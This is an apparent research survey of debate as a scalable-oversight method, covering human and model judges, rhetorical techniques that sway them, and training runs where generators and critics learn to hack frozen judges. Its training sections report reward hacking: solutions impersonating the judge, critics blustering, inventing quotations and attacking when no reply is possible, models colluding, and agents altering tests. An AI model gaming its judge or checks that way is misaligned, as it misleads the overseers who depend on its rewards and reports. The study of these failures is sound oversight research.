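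Judges were often too easily swayed by consultants. When a consultant argued against a judge's correct answer, the judge switched to the wrong one about half the time. Mainstream judges did so 60 per cent of the time and sceptical judges 39 per cent. Consultants arguing for the correct answer were more persuasive, and persuaded three quarters of the judges who had started out wrong.

Judges were overconfident in both formats, but less so after debates. Rahman and colleagues measured this with the Brier score, the average squared difference between a judge's stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower scores are better, and someone who always says 50 per cent scores 0.25. The judges scored 0.231 after debates and 0.335 after consultancies.

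### Judges without much prior knowledge

Carro and colleagues chose ten scientific and technological subjects on which they expected people to have weaker opinions, including mirror life, exascale computing and supersonic aircraft. They first asked each participant which of two general statements was true, for example that supersonic aircraft exist or that nobody has built reliable ones. They called participants who chose correctly "grounded" and the others "erroneous", and aimed for about equal numbers of each.

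The debates were about narrower questions, such as whether the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s or funded research and then concluded that they were not viable. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for three rounds, with up to 100 words per turn. One pointed out that Concorde began commercial service in 1976. The other replied, "You cannot ban something that doesn't functionally exist." Participants could not look anything up, and no software verified quotations for them.

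The experiments with people had 507 participants in total. Those in the main debate condition each judged one debate, and their accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent (p = 0.028 after correction for multiple tests). Accuracy fell from 51.25 to 48.75 per cent among participants who talked to a single consultant, although their average confidence rose from 57 to 73 per cent.

These figures do not establish that debate is better than consultancy. Carro and colleagues tested each group's final accuracy against its initial accuracy, and the two groups started ten percentage points apart. The debate group began below the 50 per cent expected from guessing, which left more errors to correct. At the end, 53 of 92 people were right in the debate group and 39 of 80 in the consultancy group. A simple test of that difference gives a p-value of about 0.24. Comparing the groups' changes in accuracy gives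 about 0.03, but that figure is not corrected for multiple tests or for the unequal starting points. The two groups also had different tasks, since people questioned the consultant in a live chat but read a finished debate.

The published figures from both studies let readers calculate how often judges corrected a wrong first answer and how often they abandoned a right one.

| Study | Format | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers abandoned |
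|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and colleagues | Debate | 45% | 15% |
| Rahman and colleagues | Consultancy | 46% | 31% |
| Carro and colleagues | Debate | 35% | 11% |
| Carro and colleagues | Consultancy | 41% | 44% |

Debate corrected some mistaken beliefs, but no more in either study than consultancy, in which the judge has an untrustworthy adviser. Debate's advantage was that judges were much less likely to give up a correct answer, presumably because a debate always includes someone defending it.

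Carro and colleagues also tested whether people could apply what they had learned to a related question. For example, after reading about the ban on supersonic flights, a participant might be asked whether an accident in 2000 involved a commercial flight or a test flight. Accuracy on the new questions was 58.4 per cent, compared with 50.6 per cent on the original questions before the debate. They take this as a sign that the benefit carries over, but the evidence is weak because 58.4 per cent was not significantly better than guessing.

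Even on the original questions, people who had read a debate did only slightly better than chance. GPT-4o answered 86 per cent of the same kind of questions correctly without any debate, so people would have done much better by copying an honest model's answer. Carro and colleagues wrote the statements and did not have specialists check them, so some of the answers they counted as correct may be wrong.

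### Models with assigned beliefs

Researchers can assign beliefs to model judges instead of looking for people who hold them. Rahman and colleagues gave GPT-4o personas that matched the backgrounds and COVID-19 beliefs of their human judges. With these personas, GPT-4o was right after 78.5 per cent of debates when the debaters knew the persona and 77.3 per cent when they did not. Without a persona, it was right after 69.8 per cent, about the same as people.

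Rahman and colleagues think this suggests such judges could supervise advanced models. But the personas did not make GPT-4o judge debates more like the people it was imitating. It agreed with those people 66 per cent of the time with a persona and 68 per cent without one. The higher score is therefore poor evidence about how biased people respond to debate. GPT-4o also played the debaters, so the experiment did not test whether a weak judge can supervise a stronger model.

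Carro and colleagues told some model judges to hold either the true or the false general belief about each subject. The table shows their accuracy before and after a debate.

| Judge | No assigned belief | True belief | False belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 85% → 90% | 86% → 99% | 17% → 6% |
| GPT-4o | 86% → 85% | 90% → 95% | 18% → 27% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 93% → 96% | 99% → 100% | 6% → 8% |
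| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 92% → 91% | 97% → 100% | 4% → 20% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85% → 79% | 91% → 93% | 13% → 8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 74% → 63% | 81% → 70% | 25% → 33% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 68% → 59% | 82% → 74% | 45% → 14% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72% → 48% | 77% → 62% | 11% → 18% |

When models were not assigned a belief, only GPT-5.2 improved significantly. Most of the larger models were already accurate, so they had little room to improve. The three small models all became less accurate, though only Gemma's decline was significant. Much of their decline came from the order of the arguments. Without an assigned belief, Gemma answered correctly 68 per cent of the time when the true side's argument came first and 27 per cent when it came second.

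When assigned a false belief, GPT-5.2 and Claude became even less accurate after reading the debate. This could reflect belief bias, but it could also result from the prompt, which told the judge both to answer from the assigned point of view and to change its mind if the debate gave it strong enough reasons. A model that keeps its false belief may be giving more weight to the first instruction. Among human participants with an erroneous general belief, accuracy rose from 20 to 44 per cent, although a change of that size in such a small group could be due to chance.

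Claude Sonnet 4 did no better with debate than with consultancy. When it had no assigned belief, its accuracy also fell from 84 to 77 per cent with a consultant.

### Do several judges help?

Majority voting, the first remedy from 2018, reduces error when judges make their mistakes independently and are each right more than half the time. If three judges err independently and are each right 60 per cent of the time, the majority is right 65 per cent of the time. If each is right only 40 per cent of the time, the majority is right 35 per cent of the time. When all three share a misconception, the majority is no more reliable than a single judge.

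Dishonest debaters can also exploit shared errors. *Judge hacking* means winning reward in training by exploiting the judge's errors. According to Carro and colleagues, *Judge hacking in recursive debate protocols*, a 2026 theoretical paper by Konstantinos Voudouris, Kristin Witte and Elif Akata, argues that a judge's systematic errors could let dishonest debaters win and that diverse juries might reduce the risk. Voudouris and colleagues also argue that high average accuracy is not enough, because a debater may be able to steer the debate towards the claims the judge handles worst. If a judge is right about 95 claims in 100, a liar who can always steer the debate to one of the other five will always win.

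Carro and colleagues tested voting by sorting 216 people who had already judged debates into 72 groups of three, with everyone in a group having read the same debate. A simple majority was right in 43.1 per cent of groups before the debate and 62.5 per cent after it. Weighted voting counts each vote in proportion to the judge's confidence, so one person who is 90 per cent confident outvotes two who are 40 per cent confident. With weighting, accuracy rose from 45.8 to 65.3 per cent, the highest figure for people in the study.

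Most of that improvement came from the debates and little from the voting. In a separate condition, where people judged a debate individually and then discussed it, 63.0 per cent were right before the discussion. Weighted voting was correct for only two more groups than a simple majority, 47 against 45. Both methods also kept the judges' shared mistakes. With weighted voting after the debate, groups were right 86 per cent of the time when most members had a true general belief and 44 per cent when most had a false one.

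People's confidence may help show whether their judgements are right. Among people who had judged debates on their own or before a group discussion, those who were at least 75 per cent confident were right 74 per cent of the time, compared with 61 per cent for all of them. Using confidence this way would not work with consultants, who made people more confident without making them more accurate.

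Discussing the debate with each other did not make people more accurate. Groups of two to four talked in a chat room for 3 to 10 minutes, and their accuracy went from 63.0 to 62.2 per cent while their confidence rose. When a person discussed the debate with two models instead, accuracy rose from 54.3 to 57.1 per cent, but the increase was not statistically significant.

Carro and colleagues gave copies of Claude Sonnet 4 different beliefs and had them discuss each debate in juries of three or seven. When juries of three had to agree, discussion lowered their accuracy from 49 to 44 per cent. Judges in the minority tended to give in whether or not they were right. When juries of three did not have to agree, minority judges assigned a true belief switched sides 29 per cent of the time, compared with 21 per cent for those assigned a false belief. The difference was not statistically significant,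 but it gives no sign that true beliefs held up better than false ones.

Mixed panels did better, with discussion raising accuracy from 58 to 64 per cent when the seven judges were drawn from five models and had different personas. This fits the argument for diverse juries, but it does not show whether the different models or the different personas helped. Carro and colleagues also did not try voting with mixed panels. Increasing the number of judges from three to seven had no reliable benefit, so a jury's composition may matter more than its size.

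The debaters argued for assigned statements without knowing what the judges believed, and none of them looked for these panels' weak points. The results therefore describe average performance. They don't show how well a panel would do if a dishonest debater chose the claims the panel was most likely to misjudge.

### Rhetoric in detective stories

In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) deliberately tried to influence the judges. They used four detective stories with known culprits. One model accused the culprit and another accused an innocent suspect, chosen because readers of the original story had found them particularly suspicious. Both debaters had the whole story, but the judges had not read it.

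A debate had six turns. Each side first described the scene, then made its accusation, and finally answered the other side. The models could interpret the evidence differently but could not invent any. Liu and colleagues then rewrote one side's accusation and reply using one of four techniques:

- **Anchoring** uses information introduced early to influence how the judge sees what follows.
- **Verbosity** makes the argument longer and adds another supporting reason.
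- **Fallacies** include straw men, false dilemmas and hasty generalisations.
- **Jargon** uses technical or legal language that adds no substance.

The researchers applied every technique to both the true and the false side. With two versions of each and one ordinary debate per story, there were 68 debates. Each of 369 participants judged one debate and earned a bonus for naming the culprit.

The techniques moved verdicts towards the side that used them by an average of 8.6 percentage points, with a 95 per cent interval from 2.9 to 14.2. If A is the side that speaks first and B is the other, this shift is

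$$\Delta = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[P(\text{A wins} \mid \text{A uses the technique}) - P(\text{A wins} \mid \text{B uses it})\right]$$

If judges would otherwise split evenly between debaters A and B, A would win about 59 per cent of the time when A used a technique and 41 per cent when B did. The calculation combines true and false sides, so it does not show whether liars benefit more than honest debaters.

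| Technique | Shift towards the side using it | p-value before correction |
|---|---|---|
| Anchoring | 9.2 points | 0.105 |
| Fallacies | 7.1 points | 0.201 |
| Jargon | 7.2 points | 0.201 |
| Verbosity | 11.1 points | 0.052 |

None of the four techniques individually had a significant effect, even before correction for multiple tests. The estimates were too close together to show which technique works best. Verbosity had the largest estimated effect but is the hardest to call a bias, because the longer version contained another reason to accept the accusation.

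Liu and colleagues probably made the overall effect larger by how they selected the debates. They showed each candidate debate to six language models and kept it only if the technique moved at least one model towards the side using it and moved none away. They regenerated any that failed. The 8.6-point figure therefore applies to rhetoric selected for its effect, not to rhetoric in general. A developer who rewarded debaters for winning would also select for effect, so the figure may still be relevant to training.

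A more serious limitation is that the opponent could not respond to the technique. Liu and colleagues rewrote only one side and left the other side's turns unchanged from the ordinary debate. An opponent who could see the new version might have named the fallacy or translated the jargon. The experiment shows that judges do not reliably discount such tricks without help, but not that the tricks would still work in a real debate, where the opponent can reply.

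Pointing out these techniques might help. Participants who correctly identified which side had used a technique had chosen that side 48 per cent of the time, compared with 63 per cent for everyone else. But they identified the side after giving their verdict, and people who have rejected an argument may be more likely to find fault with it. Only 30 per cent of participants identified the right side, and only 11 per cent identified the right technique.

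Judges also seemed to favour whoever spoke first. They found the culprit 63 per cent of the time when the honest side spoke first and 41 per cent when it spoke second. But the honest side always spoke first in the same two stories and second in the other two, so the stories in which it spoke first may have been easier to solve.

### Do the findings conflict?

Rahman and colleagues and Carro and colleagues tested whether people judge more accurately after a debate in which both sides follow similar instructions, while Liu and colleagues tested whether one side can gain votes by changing its style. A method can raise average accuracy and still be open to manipulation. If the 8.6-point shift applied to Carro's participants, a liar who used such techniques would reduce their accuracy after a debate from 57.6 to 49 per cent. They would still do better than the 41.3 per cent they started with,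 but would lose just over half of the improvement. If the honest side used the techniques instead, accuracy would rise to about 66 per cent.

Liu's results also do not show that debate is more open to manipulation than other methods, because the experiment had no consultancy condition and nobody judged a case without a debate. In Rahman's experiment, a single dishonest adviser talked people out of half of their correct answers without any special techniques. The techniques in Liu's experiment might work even better for an adviser whom nobody contradicts.

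Debate's value as a training method depends on whether manipulation helps the false side more than the true side. If it helps both equally, debaters on both sides will learn to use it during training, and the effects may largely cancel out. If it helps the false side more, because that side has less evidence to offer and more to gain from style, rewarding debaters for winning will make verdicts less accurate. These three studies cannot settle which is the case, because none trained its debaters against the judges.

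## What happens when models are trained to win debates?

Irving and colleagues originally proposed debate as a way to train agents by self-play, and OpenAI compared the plan with the training of AlphaGo Zero. Most later experiments had people or already trained models argue instead.

A trained debater adapts to its judge. Training reinforces whatever won earlier debates, whether it was a sound argument or a trick, and over thousands of debates a model will probably try both. A judge that is reliable with prompted debaters could become much less reliable once training has taught debaters its weaknesses. It could also become more reliable if good evidence wins.

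Training also changes the measure of success. Most earlier studies measured how often the judge picked the right answer. After training, only the debater's first answer matters, so success means that training improved that answer.

### First attempts with hidden stories

In *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update*, Radhakrishnan (2023) trained versions of Claude 2 to argue about QuALITY stories that the judge could not read. Each debater wrote one argument without seeing its opponent's, because earlier models at Anthropic had lost coherence over several rounds. The judge scored the two answers, and the difference between the scores was the winner's reward and the loser's penalty. Radhakrishnan trained the judge at the same time, using the correct answers.

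On 500 new questions, the judge's accuracy rose from 73.1 to 77.7 per cent over 50 training steps. A judge that trained on the same questions without arguments stayed at about 67 per cent, so the first judge had evidently learned something about evaluating arguments.

The improvement came from training the judge, since the figures for each stage of its training are averages over the same mix of weaker and stronger debaters. Training made the debaters more persuasive, but Radhakrishnan found no strong link between their skill and any given judge's accuracy, and suspected that the models were not yet capable enough. Training a judge also requires correct answers, which a supervisor would not have for the hardest questions. One proposed solution was to train the judge on tasks with known answers, then keep it unchanged while the debaters train on a new task.

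A year later, Samuel Arnesen, David Rein and Julian Michael at New York University found that training a model to win debates did make the judge more accurate (*Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*). They trained a version of Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters on the same kind of task. The judge was GPT-4-Turbo, a more capable model whose only disadvantage was that it could not read the story. They first fine-tuned the judge on verdicts from the studies by Michael and colleagues and Khan and colleagues, partly to make consultancy a tougher baseline. Before this fine-tuning, GPT-4-Turbo had agreed with consultants 72 per cent of the time, although only half of them were defending the right answer.

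The debaters then trained as follows:

1. The model debates a copy of itself for two rounds. Whenever one chosen side speaks, it writes two alternative speeches, and the debate continues separately from each.
2. At the end of every branch, the judge states its confidence in that side.
3. Each speech earns the average confidence over the branches that follow it.
4. Training makes the model more likely to write the better speech of each pair.

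The method is a variant of *direct preference optimisation*, which usually records only which of two texts is better. Arnesen and colleagues also used the size of the difference. If the speeches earn $r_0$ and $r_1$, the model should learn to prefer the first with probability

$$P = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-7(r_0 - r_1)}}$$

A speech that scores 0.70 against 0.50 gets a target of 80 per cent, while one that scores 0.52 against 0.50 gets 53 per cent. A lucky win by a small margin therefore has little influence. The debaters never trained on the correct answers.

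After training, the model won 82.5 per cent of its debates against the version it started from. The judge was also 4 percentage points more accurate when both debaters were fully trained than when neither was (p < 10⁻⁶). After consultants were trained, the judge sided with them about half the time, up from 36 per cent, but was no more accurate.

Debaters and consultants seem to have learned different habits from training. Trained debaters quoted almost twice as many words from the story as untrained ones, while trained consultants quoted 70 per cent fewer than untrained consultants, although that decline was barely significant. Nearly all the quotations in the trained consultants' second speech repeated those in their first. When an untrained GPT-4o was the judge, the ranking of debaters stayed almost the same (a correlation of 0.98), but the ranking of consultants changed much more (0.51).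 This suggests that the consultants had partly learned what worked on one particular judge.

Rebuttal contributed little to the judge's accuracy. Arnesen and colleagues tested this by giving the judge two consultants who argued for opposite answers but never saw each other's speeches. The table shows average accuracy over all stages of training.

| What the judge had | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| One consultant | 68% |
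| Two consultants, judged separately and averaged | 72% |
| Two consultants, read together | 75% |
| Debate | 77% |

Seven of debate's nine extra points came from the judge hearing both sides, and at most two came from the debaters answering each other. So the study supports using debate to train models to find evidence in a hidden text, but it gives little sign that they learn to expose flaws in an opponent's argument.

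### How training fools a judge

In both studies, the debaters defended assigned answers, so the experiments could not show whether a model's own answers would improve. A more direct test is to let the model answer a question and reward it when the judge approves. Developers already use a version of this without an opponent, called *reinforcement learning from AI feedback* (RLAIF), in which a language model replaces the human raters. If the judge isn't updated during training, its systematic errors persist and the model can exploit them.

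Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, studied this process with small models and school mathematics problems. The judges saw a problem and a proposed solution, but not the correct answer. In one pairing, a model with 1.5 billion parameters trained against a judge with 3 billion. Over 150 steps, the judge's acceptance rate on new problems rose from 69 to 90 per cent, while the model's accuracy stayed at about 60 per cent. The same training with correct answers as the reward raised accuracy by 5.4 points, so the judge caused the lack of progress.

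The model did not need an elaborate trick. One solution correctly worked out that three children had drawn 5, 8 and 28 pictures, then gave the total as 31 instead of 41. A judge with 7 billion parameters accepted it. To measure how far this had gone, Wang calculated a "fooled fraction":

$$h = \frac{\text{FPR} - \text{FPR}_0}{1 - \text{FPR}_0}$$

FPR, the false positive rate, is the share of wrong answers that the judge accepts, and $\text{FPR}_0$ is that share before training. If a judge accepts 20 per cent of wrong answers before training and 60 per cent later, $h$ is 0.5, because the rate has risen by 40 percentage points out of a possible 80.

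This measure does not detect a judge that has started rejecting correct answers, as can happen when a critic is the one exploiting it. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, therefore used the *Matthews correlation coefficient*, or MCC:

$$\text{MCC} = \frac{ad - bc}{\sqrt{(a+b)(c+d)(a+c)(b+d)}}$$

Here $a$ and $b$ are the numbers of right and wrong solutions the judge accepts, and $c$ and $d$ are the numbers of right and wrong solutions it rejects. The result is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth. In the following invented example, a model solves 70 of 100 problems both before and after training.

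| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Right solutions accepted | 63 of 70 | 69 of 70 |
| Wrong solutions accepted | 3 of 30 | 24 of 30 |
| Average reward | 0.66 | 0.93 |
| Judge's MCC | 0.77 | 0.33 |

Someone who saw only the reward would think the model had improved a great deal. The falling MCC reveals the hacking, but calculating the MCC requires the correct answers.

### A critic that trains alongside the model

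Kenton also led the 2024 comparison of debate on nine tasks, which used prompted debaters. The new experiment, also at Google DeepMind, trained a *generator*, which solves mathematics problems, together with a *critic*, which argues that the solutions are wrong. Both are the same Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model with different instructions. The judge is Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a smaller model that stays frozen throughout. One round works like this:

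1. The generator reads a competition problem, reasons in private and writes a solution for the others to see.
2. The critic reads the problem and the solution, reasons in private and writes a short critique.
3. The judge reads all the visible text and votes eight times on whether the final answer is correct.
4. The generator's reward, $r$, is the share of votes in its favour, and the critic's is $1 - r$. If six votes go to the generator, it earns 0.75 and the critic earns 0.25.
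5. Training updates the shared model, with roughly half of each batch devoted to each role.

The rewards sum to 1, apart from penalties for broken formatting or excessive length, so each role gains only what the other loses. Kenton and colleagues did not use the correct answers to compute rewards, because debate training is meant for tasks that have no answer key. They used the answers only to measure accuracy and the judge's MCC.

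Brown-Cohen and Kenton, in a blog post with the same title as the paper, explain why they think developers will need such training. Tests can show whether a program runs, but not whether other programmers could maintain it. People also cannot review all the output, since a single attempt at a long task can reach millions of tokens (the short chunks of text that language models process). They expect each generation of AI systems to judge the training of the next.

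The judge could solve about 66 per cent of the problems by itself. The generator started slightly below that level but soon overtook it. For comparison, the researchers trained one generator without a critic and another that was rewarded for correct answers.

Without the critic, the generator's reward kept rising, while its accuracy rose and then fell. Its solutions began to include passages written as if by the judge or an imaginary critic. About 90 per cent of solutions contained such passages when training was 30 per cent complete, and almost all did by 60 per cent. The judge's written evaluations shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

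With the critic, the judge's MCC remained stable for much longer, and the generator's accuracy levelled off near its peak. The generator still took shortcuts and occasionally declared a problem flawed, but it did not develop the impersonations. The peaks on problems that the models had not trained on were as follows:

| Training | Peak accuracy |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.63% |
| Judge with critic | 74.74% |
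| Correct answers as the reward | 77.30% |

The performance gap recovered is therefore

$$\frac{74.74 - 72.63}{77.30 - 72.63} = \frac{2.11}{4.67} \approx 0.45$$

Debate closed about 45 per cent of the gap, but the gap is small and its top end comes from a single training run. The figure would be 37 per cent if that run had peaked one point higher, and 57 per cent if one point lower. Kenton and colleagues calculate a 99.87 per cent probability that debate has the higher peak, but they acknowledge that this is overconfident because it treats repeated attempts at the same problem as independent.

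They consider it more important that accuracy did not collapse, with good reason. The generator without a critic reaches 72.63 per cent only if someone stops its training at the best moment, and finding that moment requires the correct answers. A developer without them would probably train for too long and end up with a worse model, so comparing peaks understates the practical benefit of debate.

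The two kinds of training differed in speed, which makes the result harder to interpret. Debate used a learning rate four times lower, for stability, and only about half of each batch trained the generator's solutions. Slower learning could itself delay hacking, so it would be useful to compare debate with a generator trained alone at the same slow pace.

The researchers also found that hacking spread more easily to new problems than mathematical skill did. When they trained on only a fifth of the problems, hacking appeared sooner. They suggest that a judge's blind spots may be much the same across problems, whereas each problem needs its own mathematics. Brown-Cohen and Kenton worry about the same process outside mathematics. For example, a coding agent that earns rewards by altering the tests it is supposed to pass might learn, more generally, that the ends justify the means. They see preventing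 such accidental lessons as the main purpose of debate.

### Why the critic needed a word limit

In early runs with no limit on critique length, the critiques grew much longer and the critic won on almost every problem. It won because the judge was biased towards longer text, and because the critic could tailor its attack to the finished solution while the generator had to prepare for any possible objection. Accuracy then collapsed, as one would expect, since the generator can't learn which solutions are better from a judge that rejects nearly everything.

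The researchers therefore limited critiques to 50, 100 or 150 words and reduced the reward when a critique exceeded the limit. The critic could still reason privately at any length. Runs with different limits had similar peaks, which suggests that the exact limit did not matter much within this range.

The 150-word limit also restricts honest criticism, since it may not leave enough room to explain a subtle error in a long solution. It addresses one particular weakness. A critic that wins nearly every debate is easy to notice, but without known answers it is hard to tell whether a given limit prevents less obvious hacking. Kenton and colleagues think judge hacking is probably the default result of debate training unless something restricts the players.

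Even with the limit, the critic learned to quibble about wording, for example whether a problem meant real or complex numbers, although it also usefully pointed out steps that the generator had skipped. It used bold type and capital letters and demanded that the judge reject the solution. When instructed to be an "honest broker" and confirm correct solutions, it often did so early in training. By the end it rarely did, and it behaved the same as when instructed to attack every solution.

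Brown-Cohen and Kenton accept a one-sided critic in principle. They compare it to a defence attorney who argues as strongly as possible whether or not the client is guilty. They think the critic may even lie as long as the generator learns to give correct answers, though they admit that its shouting does not inspire confidence.

Another experiment suggests that the critic could tell right solutions from wrong ones better than it could convey this to the judge. It learned to classify solutions reasonably well when the researchers used correct answers to reward it for doing so, but improved only slowly when they rewarded it for bringing the judge to the correct verdict. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, prompted critics helped only when they were better than the judge at recognising wrong solutions. The training experiment suggests that this advantage is not enough if the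 judge votes too inconsistently or changes its verdict too rarely.

### Weaker judges and hostile instructions

Kenton and colleagues then made the judge weaker by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its response to fewer than 50 words. Without a critic, the generator quickly hacked this judge. Adding a critic helped, and letting the generator reply to the critique helped further. With both, accuracy nearly matched that of ordinary debate with the normal judge. The reply had made no difference with the normal judge, whose performance held up without it.

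Letting the generator reply to the critic helped, even though the arguments were poor. The judge focused more on the mathematics than it did without the reply, and the generator's first solutions improved. The critic regularly made up quotations or claimed that the generator had misread the problem, and the generator responded with accusations and text in capital letters.

This experiment cannot show whether the weaker judge was easier to hack because it was less capable or because the gap between it and the model was wider. Wang compared pairs of models to test which of these matters. A judge with 3 billion parameters had a larger lead over its 0.5-billion-parameter model than a 7-billion-parameter judge had over its 1.5-billion-parameter model. If a larger lead protected a judge, the smaller judge should have taken longer to fool, but it reached a fooled fraction of 0.5 after about 26 steps,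 compared with 90 for the larger one. The judge's own ability may therefore matter more than its lead. However, Wang had only 12 pairings and could not formally separate the two effects. Most of the judges were also at least as large as the models they judged, unlike in the cases that concern scalable oversight.

In another test, researchers at Google DeepMind instructed the generator to give wrong answers. At first it sometimes revealed this with lines such as "Wait, I was supposed to give a wrong answer". Training overrode the instruction, and accuracy peaked at about the usual level, both with and without a critic. Solving the problem was probably an easier way for the generator to win. The researchers acknowledge that this is a mild test, since following a bad instruction is very different from having learned to deceive. Brown-Cohen and Kenton also warn that two already misaligned models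 could cooperate to fool the judge instead of competing.

The researchers tried two simpler remedies without a critic, but both did worse than training with the judge alone. Asking the judge to choose the better of two solutions led to faster hacking. When the generator had to write numbered steps of limited length, its accuracy peaked lower and then fell faster.

### A critic that hacked its judge

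*Research update: RL on debate games shows proposal accuracy uplift alongside judge hacking* (Wells, Velja and colleagues, 2026) used a very similar design but found more hacking. Two copies of Qwen3-30B, an open model, acted as proposer and critic on competition mathematics problems, and the much weaker Llama 3.1 8B judged the solutions. The critic spoke once in the short version of the debate, while the longer version added a reply from the proposer and a second turn for the critic.

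The proposer's accuracy on new problems rose in both versions. As the researchers had predicted, its final accuracy was between that of a proposer trained without a critic and that of one trained on correct answers. When they replaced the judge with a copy of the debaters' model, the different kinds of training gave similar results, apparently because this judge was almost perfect from the start.

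In the longer version, the weak judge became much less reliable after about 50 steps, mainly because it rejected more and more correct solutions. The critic had learned to condemn every solution in harsh, emotional language. It would even agree in its opening turn that a solution was correct, then attack it in its last turn, when the proposer could no longer answer. The stronger judge drifted in the same direction, but more slowly. Like the people swayed by rhetoric in the detective-story experiment, these judges did not reliably discount an argument's tone.

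The training method may explain why the proposer kept improving while the judge got worse. It compares eight attempts at the same problem and reinforces those that score above the group's average. Suppose the judge accepts 10 per cent of correct solutions and 2 per cent of wrong ones. Correct solutions still score higher on average, so the proposer can learn from the difference. If the judge rejects everything, all the attempts tie and the proposer learns nothing. That may be why accuracy held up against a hostile critic here but collapsed in the Google DeepMind runs without a word limit.

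Kenton and colleagues suggest several reasons for the different results:

- **Difficulty.** Qwen3 could already solve most of the problems that Wells and colleagues used, and could judge most solutions correctly. Gemini still had to learn both skills.
- **Restricted reasoning.** They think the easy problems led Wells and colleagues to weaken the model artificially, by limiting its reasoning to 768 tokens.
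- **Models and training.** The Google DeepMind team used more capable models and updated all of their parameters.

These differences are plausible explanations, but no experiment has tested them one at a time. The results also conflict less than they appear to. Both critics learned to bluster, but Google DeepMind's word limit kept the bluster from dominating. The proposer that Wells and colleagues trained without a critic kept improving throughout its run, so debate had no collapse to prevent.

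Wells and colleagues blame the rules more than the models. Their critic earned its reward only by getting solutions rejected, whether or not they were wrong, and it always had the last word. They suggest heavily penalizing critiques that the proposer can show are baseless, or having both sides make their final statements at the same time. They do not know whether such changes would solve the problem or only lead to subtler tricks. A stronger theoretical foundation may not be enough either. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou used reinforcement learning to train models in a prover–estimator game. They carefully matched the rewards to the theory, but they still present their study as one of misaligned incentives.

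The evidence from Wells and colleagues is preliminary. The main results come from one random seed, and they put more work into the instructions for debate than into those for the version without a critic. They describe the results as "signs-of-life" and do not claim that one method is better than another.

### Selecting arguments instead of training

Training runs are expensive and have many settings that can affect the outcome. Gould, Martin and colleagues (2026), in *Debate with self-play best-of-N optimization*, imitated training by selecting from a large pool of arguments, without changing the model:

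1. Claude Sonnet 4.6 writes 50 solutions to a problem and 50 critiques of each solution.
2. A weaker model reads every solution with each of its critiques and estimates the probability that the solution is correct.
3. For each solution, the researchers calculate its average score if the critic picks the most damaging of $m$ randomly drawn critiques.
4. They then calculate how often the proposer would be right if it picked the highest-scoring of $n$ randomly drawn solutions.

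A larger $n$ or $m$ stands for more training of the proposer or the critic. The calculation needs no new samples. In a pool of $N$ solutions, the chance of picking the one that ranks $k$th from the bottom is

$$\left(\frac{k}{N}\right)^n - \left(\frac{k-1}{N}\right)^n$$

The top solution out of 50 has a 2 per cent chance of appearing in one draw and an 18 per cent chance in ten. Khan and colleagues had also selected persuasive arguments, but they measured the judge's accuracy, whereas this method measures the proposer's and can strengthen each side separately.

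The main experiment used 28 problems: programming tasks, visual puzzles from ARC-AGI-1 and formal proofs in Lean. Without a critic, stronger selection on the programming tasks led the judge to score the proposer higher but made the proposer's answers less accurate, much as training had done at Google DeepMind. On the visual puzzles, it raised accuracy by about 20 points. Adding a critic reduced the hacking on the programming tasks and the proofs. A further reply from the proposer raised accuracy on the programming tasks and puzzles but lowered it on the proofs, where giving the proposer more room to think worked better than debate.

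Selecting the most damaging critiques made almost no difference to the proposer's accuracy, so an ordinary prompted critic helped about as much as one optimised to win. If that holds for real training, developers could leave the critic untrained and avoid the problem of it learning to hack the judge. The result would also weaken the case for self-play, in which both sides are supposed to improve together.

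Unlike training, selection can only choose among arguments that the model already produces. It also works on each problem separately, so a proposer cannot discover a trick on one problem and use it on the next. Gould and colleagues also turned off the debaters' private reasoning to save money. As a result, the critic often raised several false objections before it found a real flaw, and by then the judge had grown suspicious. The sample was too small to rule out a modest benefit from a better critic.

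The limited evidence from actual training suggests the opposite. In preliminary runs, Kenton and colleagues found that frozen critics did no better than no critic, and concluded that the critic has to train alongside the generator. A generator that trains for long enough may learn to get past a frozen critic, just as it learns to get past a frozen judge, and selection could not show this. To settle the question, researchers would have to train the same generator against a frozen critic and against one that keeps learning, long enough for hacking to appear. Wells and colleagues say the frozen critic is the comparison they most want to add.

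## Did these experiments have to wait for strong models?

Irving and colleagues published the rules of debate in 2018, but the first evidence that debate training improves a language model's own answers dates from 2026. One explanation for the delay is that debate and sandwiching are among the safety methods that researchers can test only on capable models. If so, this research could hardly have started sooner, and it will keep depending on access to strong models. Another explanation is that people or simpler programs could have done more of the early work, and the delay had ordinary causes, such as a lack of staff, data and money.

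### The case for using capable models

In 2021, Cotra argued that researchers should practice supervising models that are better than some people at some things, because developers will eventually have to supervise models that are better than people at most things. Until about 2019, she wrote, researchers had no access to such models except for games and other tasks with a clear score, and they had drawn up most of their plans for alignment research before that changed. They mainly worked on theory, on small simulated worlds and games, or on making ordinary machine learning more reliable, all of which she considered further from the real task than the practice she proposed.

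She expected practice to produce tools and know-how, better prepare the world for very powerful systems, and perhaps uncover a lasting solution. It would also help if serious problems such as deception first appeared in models too weak to cause a catastrophe, while researchers still had time to study them.

Cotra did not think researchers had to wait for a model better than GPT-3. She acknowledged that existing models might be too weak to hold debates or help human evaluators much, but thought simpler work on human feedback would be valuable in the meantime.

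Anthropic went further in *Core views on AI safety* (2023). It listed debate among the methods that "can only work on large models", and considered it impossible to explore such methods with smaller ones. It also gave three more general reasons for doing safety research on the largest models:

- Some dangers may appear only in systems close to human ability.
- Safety methods may behave differently as models grow.
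- If large models turn out to be dangerous, convincing evidence of that will probably have to come from large models.

Anthropic added that researchers need to retrain the model and study its inner workings, not just send it text and read its replies.

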